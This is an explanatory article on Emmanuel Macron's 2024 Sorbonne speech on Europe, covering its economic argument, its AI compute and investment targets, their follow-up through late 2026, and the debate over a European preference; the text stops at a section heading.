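# Emmanuel Macron's 2024 Sorbonne speech on Europe, AI and technological sovereignty

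## What was the Sorbonne speech, and why did Macron say that Europe could die?

On 25 April 2024 Emmanuel Macron, president of France since 2017, spoke for almost two hours on the future of Europe at the Sorbonne, the old university in the centre of Paris. He said that Europe was mortal and could die, and that its survival depended on choices European governments had to make soon. Much of the speech was about defence. In a long passage on the economy, he asked the European Union (EU) to jointly invest far more, favour European suppliers in strategic sectors and simplify its rules. He also named five fields in which Europe should lead the world by 2030, with artificial intelligence first. The French embassy in Ireland hosts the official English text, Macron's *French President delivers speech on Europe at the Sorbonne* (2024).

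### The 2017 speech and its record

Macron went back to the Sorbonne because he had set out his first European programme there on 26 September 2017 (France-blog.info, *Le discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'Europe à la Sorbonne (2)*). A few months into his presidency, he called for a Europe that was more united, sovereign and democratic. He uses "European sovereignty" to mean Europe's ability to decide its own affairs without depending on outside powers for security, energy or technology. In *Europäische Souveränität*, Müller-Brandeck-Bocquet (2023) traces the idea to the 2017 speech and adds that the idea leaves the legal division of powers between the EU and its member states unchanged.

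In 2017 Macron had given himself seven years, so in 2024 he reviewed his progress. He admitted that "we have not succeeded everywhere" and said the weakest results were on democracy, where governments had shied away from changing the EU treaties. He counted as successes the €800 billion that the EU raised through common borrowing after the pandemic, the joint purchase of vaccines, and the decision at the 2022 Versailles summit to reduce dependence on foreign chips and raw materials.

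Others judged him more harshly. Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Washington, wrote in the Atlantic Council's *'Our Europe is mortal. It can die.' Decoding Macron's Sorbonne speech* that hardly any of the 2017 proposals had come to fruition. Sophie Pornschlegel of the think tank Europe Jacques Delors gave two examples of unfulfilled proposals in DW's *Sorbonne speech* (2024), a budget for the euro area and much closer cooperation on tax. Yann Wernert, of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, was kinder, saying that Germany never answered the 2017 speech directly but quietly put many French proposals into practice. The Wilson Center (2024), a research institute in Washington, argued that it took Russia's invasion of Ukraine to bring about the changes Macron had called for. Macron's own account partly supports this, since he said that nobody had discussed common debt before the pandemic.

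Two dates explain the speech's timing. The first was 9 June, a little over six weeks later, when French voters were to elect their members of the European Parliament. Macron's party, Renaissance, was polling badly. DW reported its list at about 16% and the far-right National Rally at roughly 30%. Maurice (2024) put the gap at 15 points in *Emmanuel Macron sets high ambitions for the next strategic agenda*, while Dziubińska (2024) put it at 10 to 13 in *Macron Offers New Ideas for Europe in Second Sorbonne Speech*. The second was in late June, when EU leaders were to adopt a Strategic Agenda, the short document setting the Union's priorities for five years. Macron's advisers presented the speech as France's contribution to it, according to The Independent's *Europe is 'too slow and lacks ambition'*.

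### Why a French president can only persuade

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then have to agree on a text before it becomes law. The countries' presidents and prime ministers meet separately as the European Council, which sets the EU's direction but doesn't pass laws.

Macron has one seat in that last body. Some of his requests were also harder to achieve than an ordinary law. He asked for a growth goal, and perhaps a climate goal, for the European Central Bank, whose treaty mandate puts stable prices first, and he wanted the treaties to provide for a European preference in certain sectors. Every member state must ratify treaty changes. He also asked for new sources of revenue for the EU budget, which require unanimity.

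### The argument

Macron took his central image from the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote after the First World War that we now know our civilisations to be mortal. "Our Europe, today, is mortal," Macron said. "It can die." He meant that other powers might weaken or marginalise Europe over the next decade, not that it would suddenly collapse. Towards the end of the speech, he said this could happen if Europe failed to protect its borders, came to depend on others, stopped producing the wealth it redistributes, or lost faith in itself.

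He supported the warning with an observation about security, one about the economy and one about culture.

On security, Macron said that Europe had for decades bought its energy and fertiliser from Russia, had its goods made in China and relied on the United States for its defence, and that this era was over. He said the United States' priorities were now itself and then China, and that Europe was rearming too slowly while Russia, a nuclear power, waged war on European soil.

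Macron argued that Europe can no longer sustain its economic model. He said Europeans want the most generous welfare systems in the world and the strictest environmental and social standards, yet they invest less than their competitors and are more naive about trade. China and the United States, he argued, subsidise their industries heavily and have stopped following the trade rules. His main American example was the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises green industry.

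On culture, he said that liberal democracy was losing its appeal, partly because of bad arguments that its defenders did not challenge, and that European children were growing up on American and Asian content.

Macron responded to these with *puissance*, prosperity and humanism. The embassy translates *puissance* as "strength", but the second English version, Macron's *Europe—It Can Die* (2024), uses "power", which is closer to the French. Power included a common defence initiative and border control. Prosperity meant a "pact" covering green industry, simpler rules, industrial policy, trade, research and investment. Humanism included the rule of law, universities, culture and protection for children online.

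AI appears almost entirely in the part of the speech on prosperity, and takes up little of it. The official English text mentions artificial intelligence by name five times. The opening list of great transformations includes it alongside the digital transition and decarbonisation. In another mention, Macron explained the urgency by saying that the location of green technologies, AI and computing capacity would be settled in five to ten years, "probably mostly within the next five", which means by spring 2029. He argued that companies were already deciding where to put their capital, plants and skilled people, and feared that Europe would not get them back later. He cited no evidence for the five-year figure. The remaining mentions concern the computing target, an exemption from competition rules, and the cost of these plans. He did not discuss dangers from AI systems.

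### Does the growth gap hold up?

Macron based his economic argument on one comparison, saying that between 1993 and 2022, gross domestic product (GDP) per head rose by nearly 60% in the United States and by less than 30% in Europe.

The embassy's English translation mistakenly omits "per head" from the second half of the comparison, giving only "Europe's GDP". That would make the comparison unfair, because total output grows with population. The original French, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Discours sur l'Europe* (2024), says "celui de l'Europe", which refers back to GDP per head, so the comparison is fair at least in this respect.

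Over 29 years, the figures work out to about 1.6% growth a year for the United States and at most 0.9% for Europe. If both are right, American output per head rose by at least 23% relative to Europe's. Macron named no source, and he did not say whether "Europe" meant the EU, the euro area or something else, or how he had adjusted for inflation. Under 30% looks low for today's 27 EU members taken together, since the poorer countries of central and eastern Europe grew quickly in those decades. It is closer to the growth of the slower western economies.

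The gap's existence is much less doubtful than its size. In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, wrote that real disposable income per head had grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000 (Draghi, 2024, *Draghi's Report*). This is a different quantity over a shorter period, so it cannot confirm Macron's numbers, though the proportion is similar. As for levels, the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Draghi Report* cites World Bank figures of $81,700 per American and $40,800 per European, at market exchange rates. Because prices are lower in much of Europe, the difference in what people can buy is smaller.

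Draghi attributes this mainly to a sharper slowdown in productivity, meaning output per hour or per worker. He linked the slowdown to technology, saying that Europe largely missed the gains from the internet, as The Next Web's *EU must close innovation gap to overcome 'existential challenge', warns Draghi* (2024) reported. The Martens Centre's *Is Draghi Right* (2025) reads him the same way, with lagging high-tech investment as the key reason, but notes that Europe could also raise its living standards considerably if more women and older people worked, because GDP per head depends on how many people have jobs as well as on how productive they are.

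These explanations support Macron's warning about AI, since a continent that missed one wave of digital technology has good reason to worry about the next. They do little to support his complaint about trade. The Inflation Reduction Act dates from the last year of the period he measured, and he conceded that the gap had opened before it. They also don't show that Europe has to build its own AI industry to catch up, because using the technology widely might matter as much. *Boosting Productivity and Growth* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by French and German economists, recommended both more AI infrastructure and a faster spread of AI through the economy.

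### Reception

The most important reply came from German Chancellor Olaf Scholz, who wrote on X that the speech contained "good impulses" and wished for "a sovereign and innovative Europe", adding *Vive l'Europe!* He took up none of the proposals. The European Conservative called the post deliberately vague, and Dziubińska, at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, called it perfunctory. Both criticisms had some merit, given what happened to the proposals in May.

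Supporters liked the speech's ambition. Jean-Dominique Giuliani, chairman of the Robert Schuman Foundation, praised its "ambitious and visionary proposals" in *Macron and Europe* (2024). Maurice, an analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, thought Macron had dared his fellow leaders to be bold and made another bid to lead them. Jan-Christoph Oetjen, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, accepted the diagnosis outright a month later, saying "Yes, Europe is mortal" in *Europe will not survive if it does not evolve* (2024).

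The doubts were mostly about France. The Wilson Center saw a French agenda for Europe that other members might resist, and said Poland and the Baltic states might not agree that "strategic autonomy" had become a common European idea. Araud called it "a very French agenda" and predicted that northern governments would contest and limit it. He described Macron as "a Cassandra doomed to fail", since France has limited means and its partners want other things, but he also thought no other EU leader could have given such a speech. Leonard (2024), in *The Macron moment*, believed the ideas could find a durable base if Macron became less imperious and paid for more of them.

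Commentators were divided over whether it was a campaign speech. The European Conservative said it was, and found the rhetoric as technocratic as ever. Benjamin Morel, a political scientist in Paris, told DW that Macron was trying to improve his party's bleak prospects. Catherine Fieschi, of the European University Institute, disagreed, saying "he wasn't speaking to French voters". Maurice thought Macron was addressing both French voters and an audience in Brussels and the other capitals, and that the second was probably more important. Fieschi's and Maurice's readings fit the text better. Macron did end with the vote of 9 June, but he also dwelt on bank-capital rules and the approval times for industrial subsidies, which candidates don't usually do when looking for votes.

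### From the speech to the Strategic Agenda

Macron made a state visit to Germany at the end of May, and he and Scholz published a joint article in the *Financial Times*. They repeated the warning from the Sorbonne: "Our Europe is mortal, and we must rise to the challenge" (quoted in Reuters' *Germany's Scholz, France's Macron urge reform on "mortal" Europe*). Their requests were broader and milder, and included more innovation, more single market, more investment and less bureaucracy, as quoted by De La Feld (2024) in *Macron shakes up Franco-German axis in the name of EU defence*. On the same visit, Macron called in Dresden for doubling EU spending, but the joint article did not include this, as The European Conservative's *Macron Wants To Double the EU Budget* (2024) pointed out. Analysts at the Warsaw institute OSW (2024) explained that the FDP, the liberal party in Scholz's coalition,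 rejected joint debt, so the two governments' accompanying paper kept to points that nobody disputed.

In the elections on 9 June, National Rally took about 31% of the French vote and Macron's list under 15%. He dissolved the National Assembly that evening. In the early elections that followed, no camp won a majority and his own lost many seats. Morel had warned in April that a poor result would make Macron a lame duck. He remained president and kept his seat among the EU's leaders. The Strategic Agenda they adopted on 27 June is annexed to the conclusions of the European Council (2024). The table compares its wording with the speech and with the French and German governments' joint paper, *A new agenda to boost competitiveness and growth in the European Union* (2024).

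| | Macron, 25 April | French and German governments, 28 May | Strategic Agenda, 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | First of five sectors in which to lead by 2030 | One of eight "additional key sectors", on top of seven older ones | One of thirteen fields in which to build "our own capacity" |
| Public money | Double the EU's financial capacity, possibly through common borrowing | Full use of existing EU funds; work on new revenue | "A significant collective investment effort", public and private |
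| European preference | In the treaties, for sectors such as defence and space | To "consider", "where appropriate" | No mention |
| Rules | Several waves of simplification | Less paperwork, with a reduction target | A lighter burden "at all levels" |

AI stayed on the list of priorities, but it was now one of thirteen, which made it a weaker priority. The leaders also promised to preserve a "level playing field" in state aid and competition, where Macron had wanted exemptions. They could only invite the EU institutions to act.

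Macron's vocabulary fared better than his proposals. The Agenda opens with priorities for "a strong and sovereign Europe". The German Federal Government's account of the May talks, *For a strong and sovereign Europe*, uses the same phrase as its title. An internal draft from 9 April, the European Council's *Outline* (2024), had described the common goal as "a strong, prosperous and democratic Union". The speech may not explain the change, since sovereignty had been spreading through EU language for years, as Macron himself said at the Sorbonne.

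### How much of it was Macron's own?

Much of the economic programme was already circulating before the speech. Preparations for the Agenda had begun in June 2023. Ten days before the speech, Valérie Hayer, who led both Macron's list and the liberal group in the European Parliament, asked EU leaders for a new "competitiveness deal" (Martens-Preiss, 2024, *European Council must adopt an ambitious new European competitiveness deal*). The leaders adopted conclusions on competitiveness on 18 April. In May, the French and German economy ministers published a joint initiative, which Agence Europe's *Bruno Le Maire and Robert Habeck present a joint initiative on competitiveness* found general and similar to those conclusions.

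In April 2024, shortly before the speech, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta presented his report on the single market, *Much More Than A Market*. Macron credited the report when he backed a single market in energy, telecommunications and financial services. All three are in the Agenda, but it is hard to attribute that part to Macron's influence because he was drawing on Letta's report.

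Draghi published his report in September, more than four months after the speech. The European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* says that the Commission had asked him for his "personal vision". He called for €800 billion of investment a year and for joint borrowing, and spoke of an "existential challenge", DW reported. His views clearly overlap with Macron's, but if anyone borrowed, it was probably Macron, who said at the Sorbonne that he was reading what Letta and Draghi were writing and used the agreement among their figures to support his own request for money.

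Macron had a larger share in the Franco-German initiative of May, most of which was included in the new Commission's work programme, according to the French institute Ifri. By then the German government had taken out joint debt.

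## How much investment in AI did the speech ask for, and how much has followed?

In his Sorbonne speech, Macron set a target for computing capacity but gave no separate investment figure for AI. Later in the speech, he gave a single sum for all the investment he thought Europe needed, including AI. Governments and companies have since announced hundreds of billions of euros for AI in Europe, but only a small part of that seems to have turned into working data centres.

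### The request

Macron wanted Europe to lead in five sectors by 2030: AI, quantum computing, space, biotechnology and new forms of energy (hydrogen, modular nuclear reactors and fusion). He asked the EU to draw up a financing strategy for each. He gave a figure only for AI. He didn't say what would count as leadership in biotechnology or quantum computing, and on space he mostly defended Ariane 6, the European rocket.

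Macron called for massive investment in AI talent and in compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. He said Europe had 3% of the world's computing capacity and needed at least 20% by "2030-2035" to be credible. He gave no figure for talent. Europe could reach 20% in 2035 and still miss the 2030 deadline for leadership by five years.

Macron asked for "between 650 billion and 1 trillion more per year", roughly 4% to 6% of the EU's annual output. This covered defence, AI, decarbonisation and clean technology, and he never said how much should go to each. Two other documents give some idea of AI's share. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), written by a panel of experts for the French government a month before the speech, recommended €5 billion of public money a year for five years in France alone. France makes up about a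 sixth of the EU economy, so the same effort across the Union would cost about €30 billion a year. Geopolitique.eu's policy paper *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) estimated that reaching 16% of the world's AI compute by 2030 would cost €500–700 billion for infrastructure alone. Scaling that to 20% and spreading it over five years gives €125–175 billion a year. On either estimate, most of Macron's total was for things other than AI.

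### Who would pay

Since the pandemic, the EU had mainly let each government subsidise its own companies. Macron thought this unsustainable because it fragments the single market. He wanted the EU to use common public money instead and double its budgetary capacity, but left open whether to do this through new joint borrowing or through existing instruments such as the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund.

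Macron also listed new revenues for the EU: the carbon border tax, income from emissions trading, a tax on financial transactions, a tax on multinationals' profits, and the fee that visitors from outside the EU will pay for travel authorisation. He said none of this would burden European citizens. That is doubtful for emissions trading. European companies buy the permits and pass on part of the cost, and most of the income now goes to national treasuries, which would have to replace any money redirected to the EU.

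Macron wanted the private share of the investment to come from European savings. He said that about €300 billion of these savings leave Europe each year, mostly for the United States, where they go into government bonds and venture capital. He added that banks and insurers handle 75% of Europe's financing, under rules that keep them away from shares and risk. He called for the EU to build a single capital market within 12 months, with one supervisor, common bankruptcy rules and some convergence on tax. He also wanted looser capital rules for banks and insurers.

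These sources don't add up to the sum he named. The EU budget is a little under €200 billion a year, so doubling it would raise less than a third of even the lower figure. Adding all €300 billion of the savings would still leave the total under €500 billion. The savings are also harder to keep in Europe than he implied. A region that sells more abroad than it buys has to invest the difference abroad, however good its capital markets are, so the outflow would shrink only if Europeans invested or consumed more at home.

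Germany pays more into the EU budget than any other member and would carry the largest share of an increase. Its governments had accepted the pandemic borrowing as a one-off, and the EU has to start repaying that debt in 2028. When Draghi also called for joint borrowing in September 2024, the German finance minister, Christian Lindner, immediately refused, arguing that debt would not solve structural problems and that bureaucracy hurt companies more than a lack of subsidies. The Netherlands has long taken a similar position on common debt. These governments have a point about incentives, since a country that shares the repayment has less reason to spend the money carefully. Macron's objection to relying on national subsidies is equally valid, because Germany can afford far larger ones than most of its neighbours.

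In May 2025 EU governments agreed to raise €150 billion jointly, but the money was for defence loans. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028–2034, compared with about €1.2 trillion for the current seven years. That is well short of double, and part of it would go on inflation and repaying the pandemic debt. The German government rejected the increase the same day. By mid-November 2026 the vote had not yet taken place, and Macron said he would defend his plans for compute in the negotiations, as Njeh reported in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (2026).

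The 12-month deadline for the savings union passed in April 2025 with no single supervisor and no common bankruptcy law. The European Commission published a strategy in March 2025, and in December it proposed putting some large exchanges and other market operators under the EU's markets authority. Ireland and Luxembourg, where many investment funds are legally based, have long resisted central supervision.

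### Three per cent of what?

Macron named no source for the 3%. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, which he had received only weeks earlier, contains a different 3% figure. It recommended that France secure at least 30,000 H100 chips, the leading AI chip of the American company Nvidia, or their equivalent in 2024. That was 3% of Nvidia's expected output for the year, matching France's 3% share of the world economy. The same reasoning gave Europe a target of 150,000 chips, or 15% of the output. Macron's 20% went further than this target, which was based on Europe's share of the world economy.

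The figures it did give for Europe are much higher than 3%. Europe had 143 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, with 24% of their combined power, and the EU had 22.3% of the world's data centres. Measured by supercomputers, Europe had already passed 20% when Macron set the target. But supercomputers do mostly scientific work, and a count of data centres treats a small server hall the same as a giant one. The gap was in AI chips, of which Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together bought 400,000 in 2023, while European companies bought a few thousand.

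Later estimates of Europe's share of AI computing power are close to Macron's 3%. In February 2025, geopolitique.eu put it at 4% of the computing power in use for AI. At about the same time, Macron spoke of 3–5%, according to News Minimalist's *Macron warns Europe lags in artificial intelligence race and calls for action*, a summary of a CNN report. The difference between 3% and 4% is not evidence of progress, because both figures are rough estimates. The 2025 estimates are also nearly two years old, which is a long time in this field.

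Ownership matters as much as the choice of machines. A count by location includes the chips that American companies install in Europe. The French panel suggested inviting one of the technology giants to build in France, and noted that one or two such centres would easily double its target for the country. Taiwan requires data centres and AI compute to be on its own soil, but three American companies supply almost all of its hosting and computing power. Macron didn't say whether his 20% meant compute in Europe or compute that Europeans own. If location is enough, attracting foreign investors is the fastest way to reach the target, and France has mostly done that. If the aim is technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to build or freely choose the technology one relies on, a foreign-owned data centre counts for less. It still offers some protection, because it comes under European law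 and a foreign government can't physically switch it off.

### How fast Europe would have to grow

A share rises only if Europe builds faster than everyone else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If world compute grows at that rate, Europe's must grow by

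2.5 × (target share ÷ starting share)^(1 ÷ number of years)

each year. Going from 3% in 2024 to 20% in 2030 means multiplying the share by 6.7 in six years, or by 1.37 a year. Multiplied by 2.5, that makes 3.4-fold growth every year. The table adds the later deadline, a later start and a slower world market.

| Path for Europe's share | If world compute doubles yearly | If it grows 2.5-fold yearly |
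|---|---|---|
| 3% in 2024 to 20% in 2030 | 2.7-fold a year | 3.4-fold a year |
| 3% in 2024 to 20% in 2035 | 2.4-fold a year | 3.0-fold a year |
| 4% at the end of 2026 to 20% at the end of 2030 | 3.0-fold a year | 3.7-fold a year |

The calculation assumes that Macron's 3% is right and refers to AI chips, that growth stays constant, and that total capacity grows as fast as sales. Constant growth is the weakest assumption. At 2.5-fold a year, world compute would grow about 240-fold in six years and Europe's would have to grow about 1,600-fold, but shortages of electricity or chips could well slow growth everywhere before then. A slower world market would make the target easier to reach, but Europe would still have to outgrow the rest of the world by more than a third every year until 2030. The extra five years help less than one might expect, because other regions keep building too.

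### Pledges and commitments

On 9 February 2025, the eve of the AI summit in Paris, Macron announced the first large sum, €109 billion of investment in AI in France. Private and foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield, had promised most of it, so it was not the common public money he had asked for at the Sorbonne. Geopolitique.eu described the sum as too small and estimated that France needed €200–250 billion to have a tenth of American capacity by 2028.

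There seems to be no public tally of how much of the €109 billion investors have spent. The Israeli newspaper Maariv reported in *צרפת רוצה להפוך למעצמת AI* that slow grid connections, long permit procedures and local opposition were holding up the French projects. Meanwhile, the pledges kept growing. In *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, Stanciuc (2026) listed a plan by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, for up to €75 billion of data centres, and €93 billion pledged at Choose France, the government's yearly investment summit. The two figures probably overlap. Some construction has taken place, and Mistral, the leading French AI company, now runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres in Paris.

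Two days after Macron's announcement, the European Commission (2025) launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion, a term the EU uses for private money it hopes to attract as well as money it controls. Fortune (2025) reported that private investors had "earmarked" €150 billion of the total over five years. According to The Decoder, the public part was to come from existing EU programmes and member states' contributions, and would pay for, among other things, four computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips. If all €200 billion arrived within five years, it would average €40 billion a year, while the large American technology companies were planning to invest nearly $320 billion in 2025 alone.

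The four centres have since become "up to seven" AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training AI models, each with at least 100,000 chips. The European Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, offering €10 billion of public money and hoping for another €20 billion from companies, as McNeil reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Other accounts give €5 billion, which appears to be the EU's own half of the public money. Loupia uses this figure in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026) and counts 18 member states behind the project. France planned to put in €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Stan estimated in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) that firm commitments were only about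 €1 billion when the call opened.

EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, has joined Orange, Capgemini and others in a consortium called AION to bid for a site in France. But in late November, Euronews' *L’UE lance l’initiative AI Gigafactories* (2026) still said in its headline that the plan "could" mobilise more than €30 billion.

Even fully built, the gigafactories would not bring Europe near 20% of world compute. The EU's public network now has 19 AI data centres, and each gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as one of them. Seven would add the equivalent of 28 centres, expanding the network about 2.5-fold, which is how much world compute has been growing every year. The seven would hold at least 700,000 chips, slightly more than the 600,000 that Meta alone expected to have by the end of 2024, though the gigafactories' chips would be considerably faster. The European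 Commission had announced its programme of public "AI factories" three months before Macron's speech, so the existing network cannot be credited to the speech.

Governments can also subsidise an industry together through Important Projects of Common European Interest. Macron complained at the Sorbonne that these were too slow and uncertain, and wanted to cut approval times by at least half. In September 2026, 19 member states launched one for AI, with more than €10 billion to follow, as Krempl reported in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (2026).

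How much of this investment arrives will depend mostly on private investors. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, reviewed the EU's earlier technology funding and concluded that the EU meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private money. The article is about a proposed €50 billion fund for technology companies, but the gigafactories have the same weakness because two thirds of their money is due to come from companies.

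### One gigawatt

On 15 November 2026 Macron set Europe a smaller and more precise goal of one gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, with part of Europe's capacity reserved for European companies. Njeh reported that Macron expected this to cost about €50 billion over five years and said it would let Mistral stay in the competition. The five years run past the 2028 deadline, so the sum may include running costs or later expansion.

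Data-centre companies measure size in electrical power because the number and speed of chips change so often. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's target of 150,000 chips for Europe came to 105 megawatts, so Macron was now asking for nearly ten times as much. By the standards of late 2026 it is still modest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site operating in September, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts. Macron's goal for the continent is therefore about 6% more than a single American site had more than two years before his deadline. (Epoch AI counts only the power for computing equipment. If Macron's gigawatt includes cooling, the two are closer still, or Colossus 2 is ahead.)

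One gigawatt would also contribute little toward the 20% target. Geopolitique.eu equated 16% of world AI compute in 2030 with 20 gigawatts, which implies a world total of 125 gigawatts, so one gigawatt would be 0.8%. The plan makes more sense as a way to keep one or two European developers in business, because a company needs enough chips for its own models, regardless of their share of the world total.

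The newest project is a research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. It will combine public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as over €1 billion and the start date as the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, an average of €160 million a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

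The only available figure for the non-profit laboratory's compute comes from a weaker source, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article on the site FrenchWeb. It gives 100 million chip-hours a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running day and night all year, or roughly a ninth of one gigafactory. That is too little to train models on the scale of the largest American companies, but the laboratory's researchers are to look for new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, where a good idea may matter more than the number of chips.

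## Did the speech ask for a European preference in AI, and what became of the idea?

The speech asked for a European preference in defence and space, but not in AI. Such a preference is a rule that favours European suppliers when governments spend public money. For AI and green technology, Macron wanted a derogation from free competition, an exemption from EU competition and state-aid rules that would let governments support chosen companies. He later extended his call for a European preference to digital technology, and the European Commission has proposed laws with a similar aim. So far, no EU law requires public bodies to choose a European supplier of AI or cloud computing.

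### Two requests in one passage

The confusion comes partly from the translation. In the official English text, *Speech on Europe* (2024), Macron asks for a preference in "strategic sectors such as defence and space". The French Foreign Ministry's transcript reads "les secteurs stratégiques, la défense et le spatial", which names the two sectors without "such as". He added a moment later that the same went for nuclear power, but he did not include AI in the list.

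Macron twice specified which strategic sectors the European preference was for, and both times he named defence and space. He mentions AI a few lines after asking for the preference. In the French, he calls for a "dérogation à la libre concurrence" (an exemption from free competition) to support key sectors in transition, and gives AI and green technologies as examples in the same sentence. The English translation puts the examples in a separate clause after a dash, "this is essential for artificial intelligence and green technologies", where "this" could refer to the preference as well. An English reader could fairly conclude that Macron wanted both for AI. That reading has some support, since he had just counted AI among five "strategic" sectors.

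Suppose a French ministry wants an AI assistant for its staff and has offers from Mistral and the American company OpenAI. A European preference would require the ministry to favour Mistral, perhaps at a higher price. A derogation would let the French government give Mistral a large grant for a data centre without the European Commission blocking it, and the ministry could still buy from OpenAI. The preference shuts foreign companies out of part of the market, while the subsidy leaves the market open but can also hurt Mistral's European rivals, especially in countries that can't afford to match it.

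EU law restricts both. Public bodies must treat bidders from all member states equally, and for many contracts they must also give equal treatment to bidders from countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, including the United States. The EU treaties also ban state aid that distorts competition, with some exceptions.

Macron's evidence for the preference came from arms purchases. He said that 75% of the European Peace Facility, the fund through which EU countries have paid for weapons for Ukraine, had gone on non-European equipment. He accepted that this was an emergency and that Europe could not have made everything itself, but he blamed a habit of buying American, or at times South Korean. The figure is a reasonable argument for a preference in defence, but it applies poorly to AI, where most customers are private companies that procurement rules don't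 cover.

He also asked who had ever seen the US defence or energy department finance an emerging European company. He said many American start-ups credited to their founders' genius had lived on massive public subsidies. That is mainly an argument for subsidies, so it supports the derogation more than the preference, though the two are hard to separate in practice. SpaceX, for instance, grew largely through contracts from NASA, which was both its customer and its backer.

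### The subsidy instrument he wanted to fix

A limited derogation already existed. The treaties allow the European Commission to approve aid for an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), the instrument that 19 governments used for AI in September 2026. Normally at least four member states must take part. The project must go beyond the state of the art and benefit companies and countries that don't receive the aid.

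In return, governments may cover up to the whole "funding gap", the shortfall between a project's cost and its expected earnings. The aid can pay for research and a first industrial deployment, such as a pilot production line, but not for ordinary mass production. Each government pays its own companies. In December 2023, four months before the speech, the European Commission approved a project of this kind for cloud computing, with up to €1.2 billion from seven countries.

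Macron credited these projects with starting European industrial policy in 2018, but thought the approval procedure could no longer keep up with American and Chinese subsidies. He wanted to halve the lead times, give companies an answer within three to six months, let them know what support they could count on for five to ten years, and make the mechanism as simple as a tax credit.

IPCEIs are much slower than tax credits because, before approving an IPCEI, officials have to examine each company's plans and estimate its funding gap. Any company that meets the conditions set in law can claim a tax credit. But tax credits also pay companies for investments they would have made anyway, and the government can't easily predict the bill.

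The request is in some tension with his objection to national subsidies, because national governments fund IPCEIs, though they coordinate the spending. Without a larger EU budget, faster approval would mostly help countries that can already afford the subsidies, including France.

### How the preference reached AI and the cloud

Macron applied the idea of a European preference to AI in stages. In June 2025, at VivaTech, the annual technology fair in Paris, he appeared with the heads of Mistral and Nvidia and presented their plan for a European AI cloud as part of a fight for sovereignty. The plan relied on 18,000 American-designed Nvidia chips, so sovereignty here meant that a European company would run the service, regardless of who designed the hardware.

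By the time of the Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, Macron was asking for a European preference in digital technology. Industry groups were asking for the same. The *Joint Statement in Digital Strategic Autonomy* (2025), which the French start-up association France Digitale published that month with other European technology organisations, listed a preference in public procurement first. These groups' members would win many of the contracts, so their support was to be expected.

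The idea remained broader than AI. In February 2026, just before EU leaders met at Alden Biesen in Belgium, Macron again called for a European preference in critical sectors, giving low-carbon hydrogen as an example, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of Alden Biesen meeting, European industry calls on EU27*. He also repeated his request for common debt.

In June 2026, days before the G7 summit in Evian and the VivaTech technology fair, the United States tightened access to the most capable models of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*). At the fair, France and Germany jointly called for European AI sovereignty (Euronews, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*).

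The restriction gave Macron's side a better argument than it had at the Sorbonne. In 2024 his case for AI was mostly about growth and lost investment. Now his side could point to a foreign government limiting the supply of a technology that European companies might build their products on. Even a short interruption supports this argument, because a company that has lost access once has to plan for losing it again. But a European preference only helps if there is a European model good enough to switch to.

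European leaders drew different conclusions. In September, France and the Netherlands asked for targeted European action on developing and accessing frontier models, the most capable AI models. The Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026) also mentions an upcoming meeting of EU leaders on AI.

Two weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift, because the year before she had called European AI essential to Europe's independence. *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) likewise found that the Commission was betting on industrial uses of AI rather than on top models of its own.

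Von der Leyen's position is cheaper and probably more realistic in the short run. But it depends on American companies continuing to sell and on their government letting them, which the June episode put in doubt.

### The Tech Creators summit

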